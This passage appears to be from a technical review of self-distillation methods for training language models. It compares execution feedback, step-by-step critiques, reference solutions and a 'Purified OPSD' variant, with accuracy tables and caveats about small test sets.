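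The share averaged 30.4% when the teacher had only the prompt and 26.3% when it also had execution feedback, such as compiler errors and running speed. The version with feedback did worse in all three runs, by three to five percentage points.

Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when the reward is already detailed. That is hard to judge from this experiment, because the formula for both versions replaces the reward with the teacher's token probabilities. Both versions also did worse than the 39.8% that Barnes reports for sampling from the model without this extra training, so execution feedback didn't fix a form of training that was already performing badly. With only five tasks and very short training, the experiment provides little evidence about feedback in a longer, successful run.

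### Conditions under which written feedback helped

The most encouraging result comes from feedback that closely follows the student's own attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using a 32-billion-parameter critic. The critic reads the student's answer and a reference solution. It copies the correct steps word for word and rewrites the faulty ones, staying as close as it can to the student's approach. The teacher gets this critique in its prompt.

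| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common of 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Self-distillation with the step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The token advantages suggest why. With the reference solution, the teacher lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in a fully correct answer, because the reference was phrased differently. With the critique, correct steps got positive advantages, and the sharp drop came just after the mistake. This worked only if the critic copied the correct steps. If it wrote only that a step was correct, the advantages on that step became negative again. When a student's answer was hopeless from the start, the critic had to write a complete new solution, and the signal was as unfocused as with the reference.

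The test had only 30 problems, so the critique's lead of 5.3 points in average accuracy amounts to fewer than two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the same test to pick the best saved version for each measure. The teacher was in thinking mode while the student was not, which could account for much of the 16-point lead over GRPO. The comparison between the critique and the reference solution is better evidence that the form of feedback matters, because both used the same kind of teacher.

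Robert and Qader's rule would treat SDPO's two kinds of feedback, error messages and complete solutions, differently, because a programmer can learn to foresee a division by zero but can't recover a particular program that someone else wrote. Robert and Qader's table of feedback types lists execution feedback as helpful because of SDPO's original 48.8%, which was measured on problems the model had practised. The re-test removes that support, but it doesn't show whether the error messages or the complete solutions caused the failure.

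Complete solutions can still help. Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of each problem's solution, from the answer alone to a full record of the reasoning, against a control with no solution. On Qwen3-1.7B, the best version, a polished solution, raised accuracy 1.3 points above the control's, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On SmolLM3-3B, the full record added 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version of that model had fallen below its starting accuracy. Replacing a solution with one for another problem lowered Qwen's accuracy by about two points, so the content did have some effect on that model.

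The student's own answers mattered more than the choice of solution. Its accuracy in thinking mode rose when it trained on short, direct answers, but fell in both model families when it trained on long answers written in thinking mode, with the same problems and solutions. The loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, so training also used a much smaller share of each long answer.

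Changing the target can prevent some of this damage. Qiu and Agarwal tested a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target closer to the original model's predictions. Teacher and student both used thinking mode, so without a solution their predictions would be identical at the start and no training would take place. Any gain must therefore depend on the solution. After 100 steps, standard OPSD was 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting accuracy, while the purified version was 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. On programming problems, the purified version beat the standard one by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 6.6 on another set.

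Qiu and Agarwal had less success teaching corrections directly. They collected verified corrections of the student's mistakes and trained the student to write them. The student became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but when it continued from a mistake, it recovered no better than a student trained with standard OPSD. The test had only 20 to 25 problems for each model, and the untrained models already solved most of them, so there was little room to improve.
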